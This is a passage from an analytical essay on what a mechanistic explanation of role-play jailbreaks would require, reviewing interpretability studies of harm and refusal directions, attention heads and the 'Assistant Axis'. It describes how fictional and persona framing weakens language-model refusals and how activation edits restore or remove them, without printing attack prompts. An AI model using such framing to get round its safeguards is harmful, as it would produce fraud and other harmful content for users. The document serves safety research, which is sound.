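"Bad simulation" is a fair exemption only if it can pass the same four tests. If the network is unable to compare 9.11 with 9.9, it should make the same mistake when it plays a mathematics professor. If it answers correctly as the professor, inability did not cause the mistake. Inability cannot explain the answer about 3 + 5, because the model had already worked out the sum. The suggestion about contradictory ideas predicts that the model will make similar mistakes with other easy yes-or-no sums, but not when a user just asks for the total.

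The meaningless strings are harder to classify. Another commenter suggested that a string might persuade the network that the Assistant gives in to a desire to please, in which case the theory would cover these strings too. A third mentioned an unproven idea that some strings activate combinations of directions that never occurred together in training, and that these directions interfere with one another. Researchers could compare these possibilities by checking whether a string also changes the Assistant's opinions on unrelated subjects, as it should if it works by persuasion but need not if it works by interference.

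An exemption for meaningless strings matters little for framing, because a novel is the kind of text from which a network could infer a character. The persona explanation should therefore yield firm predictions about fiction. Researchers could compare stories in which the character would gladly write a fraudulent letter with otherwise similar stories in which the character would refuse. If models wrote usable letters equally often in both, this would be strong evidence that the character's values did not determine the answer. Supporters could still blame bad simulation, but they would need other evidence that the simulation had failed.

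## What a mechanistic explanation has to supply

An explanation can avoid redescription and still leave out the mechanism. "Smoking causes lung cancer" names a cause that a doctor can identify without examining anyone's lungs, and it predicts who is more likely to fall ill, but it leaves out what smoke does in the body. An explanation of why framing weakens safeguards could likewise pass all the tests for redescription and leave out the mechanism. Philosophers of science have studied what a mechanistic explanation requires, mostly by looking at how biologists explain things.

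### Parts, activities and gaps

Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. Their main examples come from biology, such as sodium entering a nerve cell, but a toilet cistern is easier to picture. After a flush, water flows in through a valve. The rising water lifts a float, which raises an arm that presses the valve shut. The water, float, arm and valve are the entities, and the lifting, raising and pressing are the activities. The parts must also be organised, because they would not control the water level if they were disconnected.

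A complete description covers every step from the empty tank to the full one. Machamer and colleagues represent a mechanism as A → B → C, where each arrow stands for an activity. Someone who knows that the float rises and the valve then shuts, but not how one leads to the other, is missing one of these activities.

Short descriptions are not always incomplete in this way. "A float shuts a valve" leaves out the arm, but any plumber could add it. Machamer and colleagues call such a description a mechanism schema. "Something detects the water level and something shuts off the water" is a mechanism sketch, which has gaps that its author cannot yet fill. Craver warns elsewhere that words such as "activate", "encode" and "represent" can hide these gaps. "The frame activates a persona, which suppresses refusal" is a sketch until someone can identify the persona in the network and explain how it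 suppresses refusal.

Every description also has to stop at some level of detail. Biologists who study nerve cells, for example, rarely go below the level of molecules. For a language model, the natural stopping point is the network's arithmetic, which engineers already know completely. But a list of billions of multiplications would not explain the swindler's letter, because it would not show which few made a difference.

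### Deciding what belongs to the mechanism

The philosopher James Woodward distinguishes causes from things that merely accompany an effect. Roughly, one thing causes another if intervening on the first would change the second, provided that the intervention does not also affect the second by some other route. For example, the hiss of a filling cistern always stops when the valve shuts, but muffling the hiss does not shut the valve, while lifting the float by hand does. Lifting the float would be a poor test if the person doing it had also turned off the water supply, because the water would then stop whether or not the valve had shut.

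Craver adds a test for whether a part belongs to a mechanism, which he calls mutual manipulability. Changing the part should change what the whole does, and changing what the whole does should change the part. The float passes because holding it down makes the tank overfill, and flushing the tank makes the float drop. A loose lid may rattle during a refill, but it fails because holding it still doesn't affect the filling. The supply tap also fails, because although closing it stops the water, it doesn't move as the tank fills and empties. It is therefore a background condition rather than a working part.

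In practice, experimenters change what a mechanism as a whole does by changing its input, for example by flushing the tank. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) therefore describes a mechanism's components as the causal intermediates between its input and output.

A further requirement applies to mathematical models. Suppose the water level in a refilling cistern follows

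rate of rise = (H − h) / T

where h is the current level, H is the level at which filling stops, and T sets how long filling takes. With a ruler and a stopwatch, someone could find H and T and predict every later refill without knowing that the cistern contained a float. A tank with an electronic sensor and a motorised valve could follow the same equation. Philosophers call this a phenomenal model, because it describes what the system does but not what goes on inside it.

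Kaplan and Craver argued in 2011 that a model which explains how something works must do more. Its variables must correspond to the mechanism's parts, activities and organisation, and the dependencies among the variables must correspond to causal relations among the parts. A simple model of the cistern that meets this requirement has three equations:

f = h + c

v = k (F − f)

rate of rise = q v

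The float sits at height f, a fixed distance c above the water. The valve's opening v shrinks as the float approaches F, the height at which the valve shuts, and k sets how quickly it shrinks. The last equation gives the flow through the valve, with q depending on the pipe. Together, the equations imply that the rate of rise is qk(F − c − h), which is the stopwatch equation with H = F − c and T = 1/(qk).

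The two models fit the same refills, but only the longer one predicts how repairs and faults will change the filling. If someone bends the arm so that the valve shuts with the float 3 cm lower, the final level will fall by 3 cm. If dirt in the pipe halves q, filling will take twice as long but stop at the same level. Someone with only the stopwatch equation would have to measure the cistern again after either change.

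According to the encyclopedia, Kaplan and Craver require an explanation to give only some of a mechanism's details, though critics have sometimes taken them to require all of them. The competing-objectives formula gives none, because its terms stand for rewards during training, not activations.

### Four conditions for explaining a network

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that mechanistic interpretability researchers, who study the insides of networks, are looking for explanations of this kind. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) define the field by requiring its explanations to be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

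A model-level explanation covers the network and the probabilities it computes, not the larger system that includes filters, tools and the software that picks each word. Shallow refusal does not easily meet this condition, because a harmful answer continues only if the software keeps feeding the chosen words back into the network. A full explanation of the letter has to include that loop, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that model-level explanations may not be enough for such systems.

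"Ontic" means that the explanation refers to things that really exist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of explaining that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle into it. This explanation has a chain of causes, but it is not ontic because the aether does not exist. An explanation that refers to a persona would fail in the same way if nothing in the activations corresponded to that persona.

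The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposes three tests for whether an activation represents a property. The activation must carry information about the property, and the model must use that information, so that removing it makes the model worse at its task. The activation must also be able to misrepresent the property. For example, if researchers insert the pattern for "harmful" while the model reads an invitation to a genuine prize draw, the model should become more likely to treat the invitation as a scam.

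The causal-mechanistic condition requires a chain of steps from cause to effect with no gaps. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten" refers to something real but gives no steps. Citing a correlation, a purpose or a general law is not enough either. For example, a metal rod expands when heated because its atoms vibrate more and move further apart, and the general law that metals expand when heated leaves out those steps. Similarly, "models tend to continue a text as it began" is a law-like generalisation, and a mechanistic explanation would add how the network uses the earlier words to choose the later ones.

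The last condition, falsifiability, is already among the tests for redescription. But an explanation could pass such a test by matching the model's answers while being wrong about the steps that produce them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore distinguish behavioural faithfulness (agreement about outputs) from explanatory faithfulness (agreement about what happens at each stage). The stopwatch equation has only behavioural faithfulness.

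### Swapping parts between runs

Researchers can use causal abstraction to test whether the stages of a proposed algorithm match those of the network. They pair each variable in the algorithm with a part of the network, then check whether changing the variable has the same effect as changing that part. They usually change the part by replacing its activation with the one from a run on a different input.

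This toy example adapts a task from *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025). A small network reads four colours, arranged as a left pair and a right pair. It should answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" if only one pair matches. The proposed algorithm checks the left pair, checks the right pair, and compares the results. A researcher thinks that one group of numbers in the network stores the result for the left pair. To test this, the researcher copies those numbers from a second run of the network into the first.

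| Run | Left pair matches? | Right pair matches? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: red, red, blue, green | Yes | No | No |
| Second: red, blue, green, green | No | Yes | No |
| First, with the left result from the second | No | No | Yes |

Both ordinary runs end in "no", but if the network follows the algorithm, the swap should produce "yes". The network could not get this answer by copying the outcome of the second run. The swap also tests whether the numbers store only the first colour. If they do, the answer will still be "no", because both runs begin with red.

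Researchers repeat this with many pairs of inputs and report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. In a balanced test with two possible answers, guessing would score about 50%.

The same method could test an explanation of framing. Suppose the proposed algorithm has one variable for whether a request is harmful and another for whether it is inside a story, and refuses only harmful requests outside stories. In one run, the user plainly asks for an invitation to a genuine prize draw. In another, the user asks for the chapter with the swindler's letter. The model complies both times. A researcher then copies the internal state thought to represent harm from the chapter run into the invitation run. If the algorithm is right, the model should now refuse to write the harmless invitation. If that state instead holds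 the final decision on whether to refuse, the swap would copy a decision to comply, and the model would still write the invitation.

### A checklist for framing vulnerability

A mechanistic explanation of why framing weakens refusal should supply six things:

1. A bounded phenomenon. The explanation should specify the model, the kinds of request and frame, and whether it covers how the answer begins or how it continues. Williams and colleagues point out that studies of behaviour help here, because they map unexpected results and show where a pattern breaks down.
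2. Parts that researchers can identify independently of the outcome. They should be able to find a part without first sorting the answers into refusals and letters. Williams and colleagues also separate the vehicle of a representation, such as a direction, from its content, such as harmfulness. Finding a direction does not settle what it represents.
3. The operation of each part. "Safety direction" is only a label. "Raises the probability of an apology as the next word" is an operation.
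4. The links between the parts. The explanation should trace how the frame changes one part, how that part changes the next, and how the last one changes the words.
5. Interventions in both directions, with controls. Restoring what the frame removed should bring refusal back, and removing the same thing from a plain request should weaken refusal. An unrelated change of the same size should do much less.
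6. Success on new cases. The explanation should correctly predict results for requests and frames that nobody used to develop it.

Independent identification and new predictions were already among the tests for redescription. The operations and the links are what make an explanation mechanistic.

Interventions can also show how much a part matters. Say, with invented numbers, that a model refuses 98% of plain harmful requests and 30% of the same requests in stories. The story lowers the activation along some direction from 10 to 6. Adding the missing 4 back raises refusal to 85%, while adding 4 along a random direction raises it to 35%. The share of the lost refusals that the direction restores, beyond what the random change does, is

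(85 − 35) / (98 − 30) ≈ 74%

In the reverse test, subtracting 4 from plain requests lowers refusal to 45%, and the random change lowers it to 94%. The corresponding share is (94 − 45) / 68, or about 72%. Similar results in both tests would suggest that this direction carries most of the frame's effect. Researchers would still have to read the answers, since a damaged network might fail to produce a usable letter only because it was writing nonsense.

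### Explanations that name no parts

One could object that this asks too much, because good explanations need not be mechanistic. The fact that a plumber bent the float arm too far upwards explains why the cistern overflows, even to someone who has never seen inside one. Likewise, a gap in safety training could explain why the model wrote the swindler's letter, without reference to any part of the network.

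This is true, and Machamer and colleagues do not claim that all explanations describe mechanisms. The encyclopedia distinguishes etiological explanations, which give a phenomenon's causal history, from constitutive explanations, which describe the mechanism underlying it. For example, heat explains why a balloon expanded, and the faster movement of the gas molecules inside explains how heat expands it. Explanations from training are etiological, and they can be correct and useful, especially to a developer deciding what data to add.

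Explanations that cite training do not replace a constitutive explanation, though, because training can affect the model's behavior only through something in the finished network. In the same way, the plumber's mistake causes a flood only because the bent arm lets the float rise too far.

### Several mechanisms that fit the same tests

A more troubling objection is that the tests may not single out one mechanism. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to answer "yes" when exactly one of its two inputs was on. The network had two hidden layers of three units each, small enough to search exhaustively. They found 85 sub-networks that each reproduced the behaviour perfectly on their own, with an average of more than 500 consistent interpretations each. They also tested two candidate algorithms by swapping activations. Both scored perfectly,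 and together they fitted the network in 159 ways.

The problem grew with network size. When the team widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of interpretations of sub-networks rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Language models are far larger but also perform far more tasks, so it is hard to tell from these results how severe the problem is for them.

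Sutter and colleagues proved a more general result about the rule that translates activations into an algorithm's variables. If this rule can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly mild assumptions any algorithm fits any network that solves the task. In their experiments, complicated rules even made algorithms fit networks that could not do the task. One task was to identify which of two people in a sentence was receiving something. Untrained language models with random settings scored 100% on the swaps. The translation rule was presumably performing the computation that the researchers would have credited to the network.

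This affects more than toy problems. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite two teams that analysed the same model on the same task and produced seemingly valid explanations whose mechanisms contradicted each other.

The checklist offers some protection. Sutter and colleagues fitted a translation rule on sentences with one set of names, and it scored poorly on sentences with other names. Requiring success on new cases therefore helps to expose a rule that works only on the examples used to fit it. Researchers can also allow only simple rules, such as reading a variable from a single direction. With such rules, the fit in a larger language model improved roughly as the model learned the task. But Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how simple the rule should be, and some networks may store information in more complicated forms.

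Williams and colleagues add that a network need not have one true division into parts. A biologist can correctly describe a nerve cell as firing or describe the channels that open when it fires. This reconciles explanations that differ in their level of detail, but not those that propose different steps at the same level, which Méloux and colleagues were looking for. The best way to handle those is to find an experiment for which they predict different results, such as the colour swap for the two ideas about the left pair. If nobody can find one, researchers should claim only that the mechanism fits the tests better than the rivals they have tried.

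### Control without the normal cause

A researcher who makes a model refuse by altering its activations could wrongly conclude that this is how the model normally comes to refuse. Similarly, closing the supply tap stops a cistern from filling, but the float is what normally stops it. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute about this problem. Makelov and colleagues argued that some interventions may activate "dormant pathways", routes through the network that play no part in its ordinary behaviour. Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that an explanation found in this way can still be useful for predicting and controlling the model.

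Both points can be right, since a person who only wants to prevent a flood has good reason to close the tap. But the objection is correct that steering alone doesn't explain why a frame weakens refusal. The checklist therefore also asks for evidence that the frame itself changes the part, a test the tap would fail. The size of the change also matters, because in the invented example adding 4 restores what the story removed, whereas adding 40 might force a refusal by a route the model doesn't normally use.

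Swaps avoid extreme values because every activation they insert comes from a real run. They can still create combinations that never occur naturally, such as the harm signal from a novel inside a plain request for an invitation. Researchers can therefore also study ordinary variation, without intervening. Some chapters will lower the activation along the direction more than others, and if that drop normally weakens refusal, the model should refuse more often when the drop is small.

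## How far experiments inside models meet that standard

Two sets of experiments on role-play come closest to meeting the checklist. In one, researchers tracked a model's signal that a request is harmful from the request to the start of the answer. In the other, researchers measured how far a role moves a model from its usual character.

### Harm and refusal as separate signals

The first line of research grew out of work on plain requests. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues used subtraction to find the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests at a position just after the request. According to Chua and colleagues' summary, removing this direction stopped models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), Bosco and Srinivasan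 transferred such a direction between networks of quite different designs.

Models refuse most plainly harmful requests, so a direction found in this way could represent recognising harm, deciding to refuse, or both. Zhao and colleagues separated the two in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025). They found a direction for harmfulness at the last word of the request, and it differed from the refusal direction found just after that word. According to Chowdhury and colleagues, this work also showed that some jailbreaks weaken refusal without reversing the model's judgement that a request is harmful.

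### The signal fades before the answer begins

Chowdhury and colleagues looked for the same split in role-play. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B on two standard sets of harmful requests, with each request given both plainly and inside four role-plays with professional settings. The models refused 41% to 99% of the plain requests, depending on the model and the set, but on average no more than about 10% of the same requests in role-play.

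A value of 1 on their score means that role-play leaves the contrast between harmful and benign requests at full strength. They calculated the score separately for requests where role-play overturned the refusal and requests where the model still refused. The table gives the range across three models, with each model's score averaged over the role-plays and the last quarter of its layers. Qwen3-14B never refused inside a role-play, so it has no score for the second group.

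| Request set | Where measured | Refusal overturned | Refusal survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Over the request | 0.75–0.80 | 0.74–0.83 |
| AdvBench | Just before the answer | 0.09–0.14 | 0.26–0.30 |
| HarmBench | Over the request | 0.79–0.85 | 0.76–0.85 |
| HarmBench | Just before the answer | 0.17–0.25 | 0.35–0.40 |

The scores over the request are about the same whether or not the model still refused, so a failure to notice the harm there does not explain which refusals role-play overturned. The scores just before the answer do differ, and the gap remained when the team measured both groups against a common reference from separate requests and left out role-plays with very few surviving refusals. But most of the contrast had disappeared even where the model still refused, so either a fairly weak signal can be enough for refusal or something else contributes to it.

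Prompt order explains some of this pattern, because instructions that follow the request can change activations only at later tokens, not at the request's tokens. The plain requests to the Llama and Qwen models also came with a standard system prompt, while the role-plays did not. However, Gemma had no system prompt in either case and showed the same drop, from 0.80 to 0.11 on AdvBench.

The difference between the averages for harmful and benign requests could also shrink because the network no longer detected the harm in harmful requests, or because the role-play made benign requests look more like harmful ones. The second is a real possibility, because in one of the role-play settings Llama answered 31% of the benign requests with harmful content.

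### Restoring the contrast and removing it

When Chowdhury and colleagues restored the missing contrast just before the answer, the model in the best cases again refused every request that the role-play had gotten it to answer. When they did the reverse on plain requests, up to 96.8% of the refusals disappeared.

These figures are the best results from many combinations of layer and strength, and the team computed the directions from the same requests on which it tested them. The edits were also large. The strongest restorations added 1.5 to 3 times the missing contrast, and the strongest removals reversed the direction rather than just removing it. These results show that activations at this point can control refusal, but not that a change the size of the role-play's is enough to overturn it. Success also varied with the frame. In Qwen3-14B, restoration raised the refusal rate by 99.2 percentage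 points in one role-play and by 0.2 in another.

The team then ran more careful tests, in which it chose the settings on one group of requests and applied them to another, though it had already used most of the second group in earlier analyses. Each test undid the average effect of one component of the role-play, such as the scenario. When the prompt contained no persona, undoing the scenario's effect reduced harmful compliance by 13 to 72 points across the four models. With a persona in the prompt, compliance fell by 68 points in Gemma but barely changed in Qwen3-14B.

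The same edit also made models refuse benign requests. Without a persona in the prompt, these refusals rose by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma. If the edit had only restored the link between recognizing harm and refusing, the model should still have written the invitation to a genuine prize draw. The edit seems instead to have made the model more likely to refuse in general, or made harmless requests look harmful to it. The refusals alone don't show which of these happened.

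### Three attention heads

Chowdhury and colleagues also looked for the components responsible, using Llama-3.1-8B and a single role-play. Each layer's attention consists of parallel units called heads. The team ran the same request with and without the role-play, then copied the outputs of three heads from the run without it into the other run, just before the answer.

Swapping the outputs of three attention heads from the run without the scenario into the run with it reduced harmful compliance by 56.2 points (95% confidence interval 49.6 to 62.6). Swapping random groups of three other heads from the same layer did not have this effect. The reverse swap, into the run without the scenario, raised harmful compliance by only 20.5 points. The three heads therefore seem to carry much of the scenario's influence, but their outputs alone reproduce only part of it.

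One hypothesis was that these heads distinguish an instruction to carry out an activity from an instruction to analyse it. Moving their outputs between prompts that differed in this way changed harmful compliance by 44 to 59 points. But moving outputs between two wordings of the analysis instruction also changed it, so the heads may be responding to wording rather than to that distinction.

The team also tested whether one component works through another. For the role-play's closing instructions, it had found an influential component in one layer and influential heads two layers later. Replacing the earlier component's output reduced harmful compliance by 40.6 points, replacing the heads' outputs reduced it by 34.4, and replacing both reduced it by 53.1. If the earlier component worked through these heads, holding them at their original outputs should have weakened its effect, but the effect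 stayed the same. The researchers conclude that they found "combined influence, not a pathway".

### Measuring distance from the Assistant

Lu and colleagues started from characters instead of harm. For each role, they combined five sets of instructions with 240 questions and collected 1,200 answers. They used another model to judge which answers played the role, and left out the rest when they calculated the Assistant Axis.

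Subtracting two averages always gives some direction, even if it is unimportant, so the team also ran principal component analysis on the roles, without marking any as closer to the Assistant. This method finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. In all three models, that direction was similar to the Assistant Axis, with a cosine above 0.71 at the middle layer (1 means the directions are identical and 0 means they are perpendicular). Inside these networks, characters seem to differ mainly in how much they resemble the Assistant.

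The three models answered harmful questions harmfully 0.5% to 4.5% of the time when asked plainly, and 65.3% to 88.5% of the time when the prompt also assigned a persona likely to comply. To test whether distance from the Assistant contributes to this, the team kept activations from falling below a floor along the axis:

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the axis scaled to length one, and τ is the floor. If the floor is 5 and an activation's position is 2, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds 3 units of v and raises the position to 5. If the position is 8, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. The floor was close to the Assistant's average position.

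Holding activations in this range reduced the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60% in Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, with little or no loss on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and emotional intelligence. The reduction is relative, so a rate of 80% would fall to about 32%. The researchers chose the layers and the floor that gave the best balance between reducing harmful answers and preserving capability on these same tests. Their main results compare the edited models with unedited ones, not with models whose activations were held in range along an unrelated direction.

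*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) extends the test to nine languages. On average, pushing a model towards the Assistant persona lowered the rate of harmful help from 51% to 23%, and pushing it away raised it to 58%.

Ordinary prompts also appear to move a model along the axis. In long conversations without any jailbreak, Lu and colleagues found that the user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position. Practical how-to questions kept models near the Assistant, while creative requests that called for a particular voice moved them away. A request for a chapter in a swindler's voice might do the same.

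### Why angels and demons differ

In another experiment, Lu and colleagues gave a model a role and an unrelated question, and measured its position on the axis as it answered. They asked a harmful question only afterward, so the model's response to it could not have influenced the measurement. Models further from the Assistant were more likely to answer harmfully, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Position therefore accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in harm.

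The axis measures how far the model has moved from the Assistant, but gives little information about which character it has become. For example, the demon role gave harmful answers more often than the angel role, although the two were about equally far from the Assistant. In the earlier formula, the axis helps estimate the probability that the Assistant is speaking, but not how likely each other character is to comply.

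Suppose, with invented numbers, that in both cases there is a 40% chance that the Assistant is speaking, and that the Assistant complies 2% of the time, the angel 5% and the demon 90%. The chance of a harmful answer is then

Angel: 0.4 × 0.02 + 0.6 × 0.05 ≈ 4%

Demon: 0.4 × 0.02 + 0.6 × 0.90 ≈ 55%

A mechanistic explanation would have to identify a second part of the network that distinguishes these characters. The obvious candidate is a part that represents malice, but a character with good intentions may still be unsafe. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 gave unsafe answers 60% of the time when its activations were pushed towards a prosocial persona, compared with 29% for a neutral persona at the same strength. Another model, QwQ-32B, showed no such clear pattern. Kind characters may also be obliging, so willingness to comply could matter as much as malice.

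### How each line measures up

| Requirement | Role-play study | Assistant Axis |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded phenomenon | Met: it compares the same requests with and without a role-play | Partly met: it covers many personas and kinds of harm together |
| Parts found independently of the outcome | Partly met: the team chose the heads by their effect on answers | Met: the axis does not depend on harmful answers |
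| Operation of each part | Not met: the test of what the heads do was inconclusive | Not met: nobody has shown what later layers do with the position |
| Links between parts | Partly met: role-play changes the activations and these affect refusal, but the steps between are missing | Partly met: prompts change the position and this affects harm, but the steps between are missing |
| Interventions both ways, with controls | Largely met, though many edits were too large or too general | Partly met: pushing either way has an effect, but the main comparison is with unedited models |
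| Success on new cases | Partly met: the head result held on further requests, in one model | Partly met: the effect holds across languages, but distance alone misses the difference between angel and demon |

Both lines of work therefore do more than redescribe the effect, but they fall short of a mechanism. In Machamer and colleagues' terms, they are sketches, because they identify real parts but leave gaps in the operations those parts perform.

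### Could they be the same process?

Both teams may have measured parts of one process, in which a role moves the model away from the Assistant and this weakens refusal. But the two measurements are not the same. If a role moves the activations for harmful and benign requests by the same amount, the movement shows up on the Assistant Axis but cancels out when Chowdhury and colleagues subtract one average from the other.

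They could still be linked if the network passes on the signal for harm only to the extent that it is acting as the Assistant. Suppose that

refusal signal = A × H

where H is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a benign one, and A is 1 for the Assistant and 0.1 for a model deep in a role. Over the request, H stays at 1 in both cases. Just before the answer, the contrast is A × 1 − A × 0, which is A, so it falls from 1 to 0.1. A single process would then produce both teams' results.

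Some evidence suggests that the safeguards have at least two parts. When Lu and colleagues pushed models towards the Assistant, the models mostly kept answering but redirected the user to something harmless, whereas restoring the contrast brought back refusals. The parts may also have different origins. Pushing base models along the Assistant Axis made them write more like therapists and consultants, so pretraining probably produces much of the axis. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared versions of one model, OLMo-3, saved at different stages of training. The refusal direction after post-training had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with its nearest counterpart in the base model, so post-training seems to have built most of it.

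### The experiment that would tell

A joint experiment would take both measurements on the same model, using the same role-plays and pairs of requests. It would take them just before the answer, because a refusal is typical Assistant text, and a position averaged over the words of an answer might show only that the model had refused. The researchers would then change one quantity early enough in the network that the change could still affect the other.

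| Hypothesis | Hold the model near the Assistant | Restore the contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the Assistant weakens the refusal signal | Contrast recovers | Position stays the same |
| A weaker refusal signal moves the model away from the Assistant | Contrast stays weak | Position recovers |
| The role-play affects each separately | Contrast stays weak | Position stays the same |

One more step would show how much of the axis's effect passes through the refusal signal. Suppose, as an invented example, that a role-play produces harmful answers 80% of the time, and that holding the model near the Assistant cuts this to 30% and restores the contrast. If the researchers repeat the edit but keep the contrast at its weakened level, and harmful answers rise to 70%, then the share of the effect that depended on the contrast is (70 − 30) / (80 − 30), or 80%.

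No published study appears to take both measurements on the same role-play prompts. The nearest, *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026), changed a persona direction and a refusal direction together, but on plain harmful requests. Zhong and Li derived the persona direction from instructions to be compliant. Pushing Llama-3.1-8B along it reduced refusals from 97.4% to 1.6%, but more than half of the resulting answers were degenerate (incoherent, for example) and unusable.

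When Zhong and Li removed the persona direction at the layer where they had added it, refusals returned to 96.8%, but this was almost certain to happen because the removal cancelled the addition. Removing it two layers later is a better test, and it restored refusals to 85.9%, while removing a random direction there left them at 1.6%. Adding the refusal direction back at an early layer did not help, but adding it at two late layers raised refusals to 65.5%. Zhong and Li conclude that the persona affects whether a refusal signal reaches the answer, not whether the network computes one. The design partly guarantees this, because a persona direction added after the early layers cannot affect what those layers compute.

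They also found that the Assistant Axis was nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction, with cosines of −0.12 in Llama and −0.06 in Qwen2.5-7B. The two are therefore not the same direction, but one could still affect the other, since later layers can combine perpendicular directions, as in A × H. The compliant persona was also nearly perpendicular to the Assistant Axis, which fits the suggestion that distance from the Assistant doesn't measure how willing a character is to comply.

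*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) gives correlational evidence linking personas to refusal. In Llama-2-13B, different personas put the model at different points along a refusal direction, and the model's position correlated at 0.96 with how often a jailbreak succeeded. The reported significance level implies that the correlation was calculated from only about five personas.

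### What the training explanations still lack

These experiments have done the most for persona attribution. Researchers can now measure the persona before the model answers and change it to alter the rate of harm, although they have yet to find what separates one character from another. The experiments also partly explain what happens before the opening in shallow refusal, by showing that role-play weakens the refusal signal before the model has written a word. Kwon traced part of the effect after the opening to attention and found the same dependence in models without safety training.

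Experiments inside models have given much less support to the explanations based on the coverage gap and competing objectives. A network that recognises the harm in a role-play but does not refuse may have had no training on such requests, or it may have learned that completing role-plays earns a reward. Either cause could produce the same weak signal before the answer. The work on OLMo-3 shows when refusal developed, but it followed only one training run and cannot show what different data or rewards would have done.

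*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) did change the training by giving a model an evil persona, then tested prompts meant to obtain harmful answers from it. Successful prompts that matched the persona activated a direction for evil strongly, while plain malicious requests that failed left it near its usual level. Training can therefore create a character that only some prompts bring out. But developers do not normally train models to be evil, so this result does not show whether ordinary safety training fails because of its data or its rewards.

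To find out, researchers could train four versions of one model. During safety training, two would see harmful and harmless requests inside stories, and two would see only plain requests. Within each pair, one version would receive a large reward for completing stories and the other a small one. The researchers would then measure how often each version gives harmful answers and how strong the contrast is just before it answers. If including stories in the data strengthens the contrast regardless of the reward size, that would give the coverage gap explanation a mechanism. If a smaller reward strengthens the contrast with the same data, that would give the competing objectives explanation a mechanism. If harmful answers become rarer while the contrast stays weak, the training must be working through some other part of the network.
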